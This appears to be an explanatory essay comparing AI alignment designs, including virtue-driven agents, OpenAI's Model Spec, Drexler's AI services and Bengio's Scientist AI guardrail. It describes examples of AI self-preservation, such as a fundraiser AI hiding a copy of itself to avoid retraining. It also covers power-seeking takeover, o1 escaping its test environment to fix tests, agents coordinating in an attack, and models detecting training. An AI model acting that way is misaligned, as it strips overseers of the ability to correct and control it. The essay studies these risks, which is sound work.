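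Incomplete preferences don't generally make an AI safe either, since Rob reliably defers to Alice only if he closely fits the rational-agent model and can trust her answers. The preference gaps Thornley proposes are useful because of where they are. Whether they justify the lost performance depends on how likely the AI would be to resist shutdown without them, and Thorstad is right that nobody has established how likely that is. For an agent that could do irreversible damage, it seems reasonable to accept some lost performance in exchange for a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent having the right values.

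## Character and practices in place of a utility function

Thornley's neutral agent still chooses by comparing outcomes, though it leaves some comparisons open. A more radical proposal is to build AI without final goals. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI shouldn't either. On this view, people act rationally by taking part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or sport. The essay adapts the term from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging the actions, in which good work tends to lead to more good work.

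Someone engaged in a practice is still an agent. She makes plans, weighs evidence and predicts the effects of what she does.

### Doing mathematics mathematically

The essay sums up its view as "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about honesty promotes it by honest means, and a mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics.

The mathematical example relies on Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. He lists many qualities a piece of work can have, such as an elegant proof, a strong theorem or a clear exposition, and points out that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in the others. The best results build on earlier ones and lead to later ones. Mathematicians develop a sense for this, which Tao describes as a feeling that a piece of work is "on to something".

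The essay considers it artificial to say, as a decision theorist might, that mathematicians are maximising the number of good proofs and theorems, and that Tao's sense of a larger story is a means to that end. Tao instead conjectures that there may be a single notion of good mathematics behind all the different kinds, because good work of one kind so reliably produces good work of others.

In practice, the two accounts nearly always recommend the same thing. The essay argues that they must, because the idea of excellence in mathematics makes sense only if the most excellent work usually also does the most for mathematics in future. There are odd exceptions. If a billionaire promised $100 billion for research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, that dull calculation would do more for mathematics than a brilliant proof.

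The formula restricts the comparison to mathematical actions. Suppose a mathematician could help her field most by blackmailing a minister into tripling its budget. She would have to compare blackmail with writing a proof if she were maximising future mathematics, but if she is promoting mathematics mathematically, she compares only proofs, papers and lectures. The essay cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud to argue that scientists who each tried to maximise the spread of truth would predictably turn to deception. When scientists submit their work to one another instead, colleagues can reject a mistaken idea before it spreads. An AI that influenced science only by submitting its work to other scientists would be subject to the same check.

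It is hard to say which actions count as mathematical. An AI mathematician has to run programs and search for papers, and it might also want to buy computing time or, in the essay's extreme case, harvest the Earth for it. The essay suggests pairing each practice with a support practice, which obtains resources and has its own standards. But a marriage-therapist AI on Mars could look after its couple perfectly and still strip the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist. The essay answers that virtues such as kindness and honesty are also practices, and that they apply to everything an agent does. The AI's safety therefore depends mostly on its virtues.

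### A decision rule for virtues

The essay proposes a rule for an agent with a virtue. Every action a gets a rating x(a), for honesty, say, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a]),

where E[X | a] is the expected total rating of the agent's own later actions if it does a. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower.

Suppose the virtue is corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. The charity's staff plan to retrain their AI fundraiser, and the AI expects the retraining to make it less corrigible. Let f be the action's rating for corrigibility, from 0 to 10, and let g be a bonus of 0.3 for every thousand corrigible acts the AI expects to perform later, up to a limit of 3.

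| Action | Rating now | Corrigible acts expected later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the retraining and say nothing | 8 | 2,000 | 8.6 |
| Warn the staff, then accept their decision | 9 | 6,000 | 10.8 |
| Hide a copy of itself from the staff | 1 | 9,000 | 3.7 |

An AI that maximised its lifetime total of corrigible acts would hide the copy to stay correctable, even though hiding it means resisting correction. The essay warns that such an AI might even remake the world by force to prevent people from changing it. Under the proposed rule, the AI warns the staff instead. It would still give up a little corrigibility now for a large gain later, since an action rated 8 that led to 10,000 corrigible acts would total 11.

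The rule makes the AI's choices less coherent. An act can be worth up to 10 points when the AI is choosing it, but only a tiny fraction of a point when it lies in the future. The AI might therefore agree today to a plan that requires one deception next week and leads to much more corrigible behaviour afterwards, and then refuse to carry out the deception. If it had paid to join the plan, it would have wasted its money, like the woman who paid twice to move Yudkowsky's switch. An AI that foresaw its own refusal would not join. The rating could also count agreeing to deceive as a failure of corrigibility.

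The essay argues that practices are more stable than goals. Suppose a government tries to promote democracy with a secret police force, and raises the force's budget whenever it reports finding an enemy of democracy. The force may grow until it distorts the government's aims. Promoting democracy by democratic methods strengthens democratic habits instead. Similarly, according to the essay, an AI that promotes kindness kindly should be less likely to develop internal processes that work against its values.

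This depends on whether virtue and ability can grow together in training. The essay concedes that the most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but argues that a nice manager can keep getting more effective without becoming less nice, because many techniques are both nice and effective. If an AI had no virtuous way to learn some necessary skill, training it in that skill would erode the virtue. The essay presents this compatibility with growing ability as a condition a virtue must meet, but doesn't show that any virtue meets it. Under the essay's approach, the ratings would also come from a language model, so an AI trained on them might learn to please the rater rather than to be kind.

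### Virtues as a target for developers

*Aligning to Virtues* (2026), a post on an alignment forum, reaches a similar position by comparing the targets developers already use. An AI that pursues outcomes has a reason to gain power, which brings it into conflict with people who want something else or don't trust it. An AI that follows fixed rules is safer, but the rules are often too strict or too loose. An obedient AI can do great harm if its user is a terrorist or a would-be dictator. The post instead proposes virtues such as integrity and kindness, partly because people want them in politicians.

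A virtue can cover cases that a rule misses. Someone who follows the rule "never lie" can mislead people with true statements, but an honest person tries to make sure that others have understood her. An AI with virtues can also take its circumstances into account. For example, it might treat an instruction given to many copies of itself differently from one given to it alone.

The post concedes that virtues leave an AI more room to decide how to act, which makes it harder to tell whether the developers have succeeded. A tester can check a ban on promising refunds by searching the transcripts for promises, but to check for kindness, the tester has to judge whether refusing a particular refund was kind. The post replies that AI in general will become harder to check, so developers may as well plan for it. This is only a partial answer, because developers can still choose how much of an AI's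 behaviour to leave to its judgement.

Commenters questioned the claim that people agree more about virtues than about outcomes. One wrote that people may agree that duty and honour are good but still disagree about whom they owe a duty to and which kind of honour is good, and noted that people have killed for honour. Another asked whether anyone would want the US aviation regulator to be run by an honest AI that didn't think hard about consequences, since the regulator's job is to prevent plane crashes. Someone replied that an AI with the sole objective of preventing crashes would destroy every plane. Both examples are caricatures. A good regulator has to predict consequences well and also care about how it achieves them, and an AI with virtues could do both.

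A more serious difficulty is that an AI with subtly wrong virtues might resist its makers' attempts to correct it. The post counts such resistance as an advantage because a virtuous AI might keep its values when someone tries to train it to do harm. One commenter gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 as an example of a virtuous model that resisted attempts to change it. Making corrigibility one of the virtues would help, but it would also make the AI easier for a malicious overseer to retrain.

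### Values with their reasons attached

Developers need a way to write good values down before they can train an AI to have them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two usual ways, preference rankings and plain text, are inadequate. A preference ranking omits people's reasons, as Zhi-Xuan's earlier paper argued. Plain text can include reasons, but it doesn't determine how one value bears on another. If an AI is told to "be helpful to users" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether it should give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. Adding "be safe" after something goes wrong may make the AI refuse to give any medical advice.

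Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which set conditions on what can count as a value without prescribing which values to hold. A model might exclude things, such as wealth, that people want only as a means to something else. It might also require that a value be connected to a real social practice, or that it improve on an earlier value, for instance by accounting for something the earlier one left out.

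Their most developed example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews went beyond slogans to find out what people would pay attention to when making the choice. Some who at first wanted the AI to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a particular situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% said both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

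That figure shows that people accepted the method, but not that an AI trained on the graph would behave well. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". A thick model also doesn't determine what kind of agent uses it. Developers could train an AI to maximise its agreement with the graph, which would bring back the dangers of maximising an imperfect measure.

### Whether virtue-driven AI would seek power

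In *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?*, MacDermott (2025) asks how much it would matter if developers aimed for a virtue and missed slightly. If they aim for an AI that maximises human flourishing and get one that maximises something subtly different, the AI may find that the best way to do so is to take over the world first. MacDermott asks whether there is any reason to think that a "schmoyal schmend", the result of aiming for a loyal friend and missing slightly, would also want to take over the world.

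The AI MacDermott has in mind can still pursue outcomes. It might plan every detail of a birthday party, but only because a good friend would. One commenter replied that power would help with any virtue, so an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to others could seize control and enforce equality on everyone. Another answered that a virtuous AI takes the virtuous action now, without trying to maximise virtue over time. MacDermott thought this distinction was central to his question and found both kinds of AI conceivable.

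The decision rule in *After Orthogonality* uses a bounded term, g, to limit how much an AI values power. If the limit is 3, even absolute power is worth at most 3 points to the AI, and it will refuse to seize power if it would lose more than 3 points by doing so. A takeover would involve deception or violence, which an honest or kind AI would rate very low. But suppose training aimed at reliability and produced only punctuality. A takeover doesn't require being late, so the AI would lose nothing by it and would gain more chances to be punctual. Similarly, training aimed at loyalty might produce a trait that rules out betraying a friend but not harming strangers. A virtue-driven AI should therefore have less reason than a maximiser to seek power, but only if the trait it learned gives it reason to reject the means of getting power.

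In another reply, a commenter argued that a virtue describes a policy without explaining what generates it. Consequentialism offers a general method for turning intelligence into action, which is to predict the results of each option and choose the one with the best results. The commenter had tried to find an equivalent for virtue and failed. A programmer could code a loyal friend's response to every situation, and the program would have no tendency to seek power, but the work would grow with the number of situations. Someone objected that virtue does use intelligence, because it takes practical wisdom to see what a friend needs. The first commenter answered that this still requires a rule for getting from intelligence to choices.

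The rule in *After Orthogonality*, to choose the action with the highest combined score, only partly fills this gap. It assumes that something can rate any action for loyalty or kindness, and how to do that is most of what needed explaining. Language models make this assumption more plausible than it was for hand-written programs, since they can judge cases that no programmer listed. It is less clear that their ratings would remain sound if a capable AI searched for actions that scored well.

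The planning inside such an AI is also a risk. Another commenter argued that if designers knew how to keep an outcome-seeking planner serving a virtue, they could probably use the same technique to keep it serving people. For some very difficult tasks, such as stopping other AIs from taking over, gaining power may be the easiest method. Another commenter on MacDermott's question expected virtue-driven AI to be safer, but thought it would still seek useful means to some extent, because doing so is part of how general intelligence works.

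### Redescribing virtue as utility

During the same discussion, someone claimed that anything that makes decisions has an implicit utility function. Shah's example of a twitching robot shows that this is true if utilities can depend on everything the agent does. The Gradient's essay accepts the point in its notes and says that a virtuous agent's utility function would look unnatural. It therefore defines a consequentialist by what the agent's utilities depend on. Roughly, a consequentialist's utility for a whole course of events would change little if only its own action were different, while a virtuous agent's could change a great deal.

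MacDermott's thread gives an abstract example of why this matters, which can be adapted to an AI that records how many people are in an office. If its virtue is to report honestly, it writes down what it sees, but if its goal is for the record to match the number of people, it has a reason to lock the doors, because an office where nobody comes or goes is easier to count. We could describe the honest AI as maximising a utility function that rewards writing down what it sees, but that description would give us no reason to expect it to lock the doors. Tarsney's theorems about power also wouldn't apply directly, since they assume that agents care only about final outcomes.

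### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Developers' published descriptions of how their models should behave mix these approaches. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI generally outrank those from developers, which in turn outrank those from users. A few hard rules have no exceptions, while users or developers can override the defaults.

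On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version asks for obedience, judgement and attention to outcomes in different places:

| Kind of request | Examples |
|---|---|
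| Obedience | Follow the chain of command; respect firm safety limits; accept correction and shutdown |
| Judgement | Use context to work out what people intend; follow relevant social norms; attend to the circumstances of those affected |
| Outcomes | Take account of foreseeable consequences; control side effects |

The obedience extends to oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section under which models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes that they also should not get around a restriction by delegating. At least as written, that addresses the fundraiser's trick of writing a second program that ignores the off switch.

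The Spec also limits the judgement it asks models to use. A model may tell a user she might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as her decision. It can also attend to outcomes without maximising them, because the Spec gives it no total to increase.

Mowshowitz describes the five values as principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the difference has, if anything, grown. In the earlier Spec, OpenAI used whole sections to ask the model to love humanity and be curious, but it cut these back as part of retiring guidance on style. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake because he thinks loving humanity is more than a matter of style.

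A rule and a virtue could lead to different behaviour in one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The Spec approves an answer that provides the plan and counts one that first raises ethical questions as a violation. An AI with a strong concern for people's health might well raise those questions. OpenAI's reason for the rule is that a company would be deciding moral questions for everyone if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society.

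OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence won't make written guidance unnecessary. In mathematics, a capable model can often do without detailed rules because there is an objective test of success, but people disagree about what counts as helpful or safe. If "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would make all the difficult choices. Compliance with explicit guidance is also easier to test than good character would be. OpenAI scored its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with an earlier version of the Spec, though such a score covers only the cases someone thought to test.

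Edelman and colleagues criticise the Model Spec as an example of values written as plain text. This is only partly fair, because the Model Spec's chain of command settles many conflicts between instructions. But when values of equal authority conflict, such as honesty and care, the model has to use judgement. OpenAI accepts that as AI becomes more autonomous, trust will depend more on dispositions such as communicating uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises.

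Writing down a character or a set of rules doesn't make a model adopt it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

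## AI designed without goals of its own

Developers who can't be sure what values training has given a model might prefer to build one with no values of its own. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested Google Maps as a pattern for advanced AI. Google Maps scores several routes by distance and traffic and shows the user the best one. If she dislikes it, she can ask for another, and the program has no goal that tricking her would serve. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. A tool and an agent may both work out which action scores highest, but the tool shows the action to the user, while the agent carries it out. The essayist Gwern quotes the proposal and argues against it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

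### Services instead of a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that the rational-agent model carries over assumptions from human minds. The model began as an idealised human decision-maker. Theorists then removed the human values and weaknesses but kept the single decision-maker. Studies of AI often also assume that an advanced system will exist continuously as an individual, learn from its own experience, improve by changing itself, and pursue goals in the wider world. Animals mostly live like this, but software doesn't have to. A company can train a driving program on data from thousands of cars, copy it, run it only when needed, and later replace it with a better version.

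Drexler proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task. A translation program, for example, would do its job better if it understood history, psychology and chemistry. It could know more about the world than any person and still use that knowledge only to translate.

Suppose a city uses AI services to help build a bridge across its harbour. None of the services needs a view about what the harbour should look like in thirty years. One service turns the council's request into a specification and asks about anything unclear, such as whether ships must pass underneath. Several design services propose bridges, and other services look for flaws in them. A model trained on what people have written about building projects predicts residents' objections. The council then picks a design. If no existing service can test it against the harbour's unusual tides,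 a development service builds one that can. Once the bridge is open, monitoring services report problems to the people and programs developing the next version of each service.

The system as a whole has no obvious utility function. A design service might score well if the council picks its bridge, and a critic if it finds a flaw in that bridge. Even if both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, their utilities can't be added up in any standard way, and the conflict between them is useful to the council. The council can also question the critic alone, which would be impossible if the critic and designer were one agent. The axioms barely constrain a simple service, since a program that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices.

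Drexler (2019) calls his account "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from January of that year, so it is a forecast as well as a design. He expected developers to automate AI research one task at a time, so that AI would improve AI without any single system rewriting itself. He also expected powerful services to arrive before general-purpose agents, so those agents would add little to what the services already offered.

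### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. In their view, the danger they fear arises only if an AI combines intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state how probable an answer is. In terms of the rational-agent model, it would have beliefs but no utility function.

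The design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigns to the data. As in AIXI, the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe the theory.

This matters most when Scientist AI acts as a guardrail, a check on what another AI proposes to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's computers, and two theories fit the test results. Under theory A the patch is sound, and under theory B it corrupts records when two people save at once. B takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of A's weight. But the tests showed an odd delay that is three times as likely under B. The weights are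 now 4 to 3, or 57% for A and 43% for B. If the chance of serious harm is 1% under A and 20% under B, the overall chance is

0.57 × 1% + 0.43 × 20% ≈ 9%.

A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the patch. A system that kept only the best theory would report a 1% risk and let the patch through. Bengio and colleagues would be similarly cautious with an ambiguous safety rule, rejecting an action that breaks the rule on any reasonably plausible reading.

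The paper suggests training the world model with methods that teach a neural network to propose theories in proportion to their weights. If three theories have weights of 6, 3 and 1, the network should learn to propose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a network that maximised its score could propose only the first. The inference machine would then learn largely from imaginary cases that the world model generates. The paper compares this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. Playing well takes a large network, but that network can learn by playing against itself. Researchers have so far used the methods suggested for the world model only on narrow subjects with short theories, and it is unclear whether those methods will work at the scale of today's leading models.

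### Why it might not acquire goals

Bengio and colleagues rely on several safeguards. Training compares the system's answers with a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after someone reads an answer. Each well-posed question has one correct probability, given the data and the prior, so a perfectly trained system could not slant its answers. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard to pursue a plan.

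A question can have more than one correct answer, because a prediction can make itself true. If Scientist AI announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but if it announces that the bank is safe, the bank may survive. Either forecast could prove accurate, so the AI could steer events by choosing between them. The proposed remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

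A theory might also contain a hidden agenda, but according to the paper, an agenda takes extra bits to state, and ten extra bits divide a theory's prior probability by 1,024. This is a good reason to expect few such theories in the world model. It doesn't rule out something like a goal in the network that does the calculating, because nobody writes down that network's weights as a theory.

### Work since 2025

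Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its researchers and their co-authors published a fuller safety argument in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They argue that language models may pick up human drives along with the facts because they learn to continue human text. The new design would first rewrite most training text as a record of who said what. For example, a forum post claiming that a vitamin cures colds becomes "a user wrote that this vitamin cures colds". The system must then explain why the user wrote it. The vitamin may work, or the user may sell vitamins. The paper sets requirements for this rewriting but does not supply a finished method.

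It also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make serious harm too likely even with a guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof groups untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

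The inequality is close to a matter of definition, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. R is thought to be small because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan needs twenty separate approvals, and a predictor wrongly gives each one a tenth of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all twenty is 1 in 10²⁰. A hidden aim could cause all twenty errors, but the paper argues that predictors with such an aim are rare and that training gives them no advantage because it never scores consequences. This is plausible if the aim plays no part in prediction, but less certain if a network learns to predict human schemers by developing machinery that could itself scheme.

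The proof does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or several predictors interacting.

The patch calculation used the law of total probability, under which a direct answer about the risk should match the average over theories. If a model gave a 3% risk when asked directly but 9% when asked theory by theory, its answer would depend on how someone divided up the question. Scientist AI's training would penalise such conflicts. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether leading language models are this consistent without special training, and cites earlier evidence that they break simpler rules, such as the requirement that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

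In another experiment, researchers at LawZero disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked the model to identify the sentence. All the models they tested could do this, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique that developers have used in training, and the researchers discuss whether such a signal could let a model detect that it is being trained.

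LawZero has not yet released a working Scientist AI. Its funding to build one includes CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

### The case for agents

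Gwern argues that agents will displace tools because they are more useful and learn better. If a trade takes one second for a program's calculation and one second for a person's approval, a faster program can at most double the speed of trading as long as the person must approve each trade. People may also stop improving the results. In chess contests between human-computer teams, the humans at first improved on the computer's moves, but by about 2007 teams increasingly lost through human errors, including misplaced mouse clicks.

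Gwern argues that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

This argument uses a broad sense of "agent". Choosing which data to study is an action, but it doesn't require a preference about the world outside the computer. Scientist AI would make choices of this kind. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment gives one bit of information about which is right if they predict opposite results, and none if they predict the same result. The system could recommend that people run an experiment on which the theories disagree, without preferring either result. Gwern's comparison of the best agent with the best tool also doesn't establish how large the difference is, or whether the best agent would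 be safe.

The argument from usefulness is harder to answer. A guardrail could replace the person who approves each trade and do the job much faster, but this would make agents easier to use without removing the demand for them.

### Asking a predictor for a plan

A system without goals can still describe how to achieve someone else's. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking a tool for the best plan the owner's resources allow. Those resources include the tool, so the best plan may be to let it run as an agent. If the charity in the earlier examples asked how to raise the most money this year, an accurate answer might be to give the AI control of the accounts and disable its off switch.

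The charity could refuse, and if it asked, an honest predictor would tell it the likely consequences. But a user could write a short program that keeps asking the predictor what a good fundraiser would do next and carries out each answer. The program and the predictor together would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for harm. They add that law and regulation would also be needed.

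How developers score advice affects the danger. Suppose plan A would raise $100,000 but the staff would follow it only 30% of the time, while a more flattering plan B would raise $60,000 and they would follow it 90% of the time. Training an AI on the money actually raised favours B, which brings in $54,000 on average compared with $30,000 for A, and more generally favours persuasive advice. Training it on what each plan would raise if the staff followed it favours A. Drexler recommends the second method, though he warns that competition may still favour AI that tells people what they want to hear.

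### Services that act together

Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an agent, and that one might emerge unintentionally. But he thinks collusion between services is fragile and easy for developers to disrupt. A fixed function, such as a translator that maps each text to one output, can't negotiate or change its behaviour to suit a partner.

Today's language models fit this description poorly. Their weights may be fixed, but they can read one another's messages and change what they do in response. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. The agents in that attack were general-purpose, not the narrow services that Drexler recommends, so the attack is stronger evidence against the way companies now build teams of AI than against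 his design.

Building every service from the same model also weakens the checks between them. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous bridge designs. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous designs will get past both. If they are copies of one model and make the same errors, 10% will get past both, because the second checker will catch nothing the first missed.

### How people use AI now

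Companies now sell their leading models as agents, and customers use them alone and in teams. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand. It also argues that training models to be effective makes them more driven, and cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

Science is also moving towards agents, although Bengio and colleagues think it can do without them. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out research from the first idea to the finished paper, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. Rowstron and Chadha's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes AI that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments in automated laboratories and starts again with the results. These systems show that many developers prefer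 to build agents, but not that science needs them.

Drexler expected AI to take over the work of improving AI through many separate tasks rather than through one machine that rewrites itself, and his forecast has held up well. Hemmadi (2026) reports on Primus, a product that uses AI agents to search the literature, form a theory and write a paper. Its makers have applied it first to AI research and are among several companies competing to build self-improving systems.

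What customers buy is evidence against his forecast that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value. They pay for one broad model that can plan and carry out a long job, whereas he expected them to combine narrower services. He was writing mainly about agents that transform themselves without limit, and today's agents are closer to the stable, task-oriented ones he counted as services. But they are much more general than the bridge-design and translation services he described, and people give them much more freedom to act.

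LawZero is planning for a world with many AI agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI's first job will be to monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that are too risky. Bengio and colleagues say that such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. In the short term, they would build it by adapting an existing leading model, which has already learned to imitate people. They have more trust in a version trained from the start to explain what people write, but that version would first have to become as capable as the agents.
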